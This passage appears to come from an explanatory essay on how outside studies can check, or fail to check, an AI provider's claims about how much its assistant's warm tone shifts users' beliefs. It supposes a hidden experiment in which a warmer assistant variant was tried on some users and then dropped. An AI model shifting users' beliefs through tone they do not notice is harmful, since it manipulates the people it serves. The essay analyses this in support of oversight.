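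Outside studies are weaker evidence against a claim about the average user. Suppose the provider reports that its warm tone changed beliefs by 0.1 points, with an interval from about −0.25 to 0.45. An outside study with a panel the size of the X study's finds a change of two points, with an interval from about 1.3 to 2.7. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, but the provider could say that paid panel members aren't typical users or that the researchers' instruction was warmer than its own tone. The provider would still have a discrepancy to explain, and a regulator would have a reason to request the assignment record.

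Outside studies can't show what the provider has found and kept to itself. A team that measures a two-point effect can't tell whether the provider measured the same effect a year earlier. The team also can't test a version that the provider tried on 1% of users and then dropped. If a few of those users later donated their chats, a researcher might notice some unusually warm replies. But the researcher couldn't tell from the chats whether the replies came from an experiment, how the other users' beliefs compared, or why the provider ended the experiment.
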